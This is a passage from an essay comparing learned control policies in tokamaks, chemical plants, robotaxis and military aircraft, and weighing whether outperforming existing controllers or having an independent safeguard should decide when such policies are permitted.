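| Safe fallback | usually stopping | steady flight | manual control or shutdown | ending the pulse, if time allows | landing, or hitting the net |
| What is hard to simulate | people | opponents and sensor noise | unusual chemical conditions | fast instabilities | camera images |
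| Evidence about failures | millions of miles a week | few flights | few plants | many short pulses | many cheap crashes |

The speed of a decision is a poor guide to whether a learned policy should make it. A tokamak's policy has far less time to act than a robotaxi's, but its errors mainly damage equipment that belongs to the people who chose to use it. A chemical plant's policy has minutes to act, yet it could need a stronger safeguard because a single accident might kill many people.

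Simulators also work better in some of these settings than in traffic. Air, liquids and plasma follow physical laws, and engineers can check a simulator against measurements from the same aircraft, column or tokamak. A traffic simulator has to predict what strangers will do. The dogfights are also hard to simulate because the opponent is a person trying to be unpredictable, but a test team can brief that person and agree on limits beforehand.

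### Is beating the existing controller enough?

One simple principle is to permit a learned policy wherever it outperforms the person or conventional program it replaces. This works well for a tokamak, where a laboratory can try both controllers and count the lost pulses. It is also reasonable for robotaxis on city streets, where injury crashes are common enough to compare.

The principle works badly for a dangerous plant. Suppose that human operators spoil ten batches a year and a learned policy spoils one. But the policy raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people from one in a million to one in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 0.00005 to 0.005 a year. After four years, the company will probably have recorded fewer spoiled batches and no explosions, so its data will favour the policy.

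As a defender can rightly point out, this policy does not really beat the operators, because a fair comparison has to include the explosion. But the company couldn't find that out by running the plant. To show that explosions happen less than once in 10,000 years, it would need about 30,000 plant-years without one. It has to estimate the risk by analysing what the valves can do and whether the interlocks would prevent an explosion. The principle therefore gives the right answer here only if someone has already done this analysis, which the principle seems to make unnecessary.

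It also encourages replacements that bring little benefit. ENEOS kept conventional controllers where they worked well, although a learned policy might have saved a little more steam. A company with a reliable, well-understood controller should require more than a slight gain before it accepts a risk it can't measure.

### Is an independent safeguard necessary?

A stricter principle would permit a learned policy only where an independent safeguard can prevent the worst outcome. ENEOS followed a similar principle, and its production-technology manager told a conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The principle suits a chemical plant because interlocks and emergency shutdown can protect people regardless of why the policy chose a setting. Under it, the company also does not need statistical evidence that would take 30,000 years to collect.

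The principle would forbid a tokamak policy whose errors no backup can correct in time, although only the laboratory's equipment is at stake. This is easy to fix by counting only serious harm to people, or only harm to people who have not accepted the risk. Road traffic is more difficult because a car can't always stop in time, so some deaths will remain possible however good the runtime check is. Applied strictly, the principle would have kept Waymo off city streets, and by Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes over the same distance.

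A defender of the principle might reply that a safeguard only has to make the worst outcome very unlikely. That requires a limit on how likely it can be, and the obvious way to set one for traffic is by how often human drivers kill people, which brings back the comparison with the existing controller.

The principle can also be too easy to satisfy on paper. A safety pilot counts as an independent safeguard, but not if the pilot has only one second to prevent a collision. Uber's test car in Tempe had a human supervisor and still killed a pedestrian. A company should have to show that the safeguard can act in time against the errors its policy actually makes.

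An uncrewed aircraft that carries passengers over a city would be a hard case for both principles. Conventional aircraft crash so rarely that comparing its safety with theirs would take an enormous number of flights, and it could not stop in midair if its policy failed. People on the ground would bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. A record like the X-62A's, from a small number of flights with safety pilots aboard, would be far too little evidence to approve such an aircraft.
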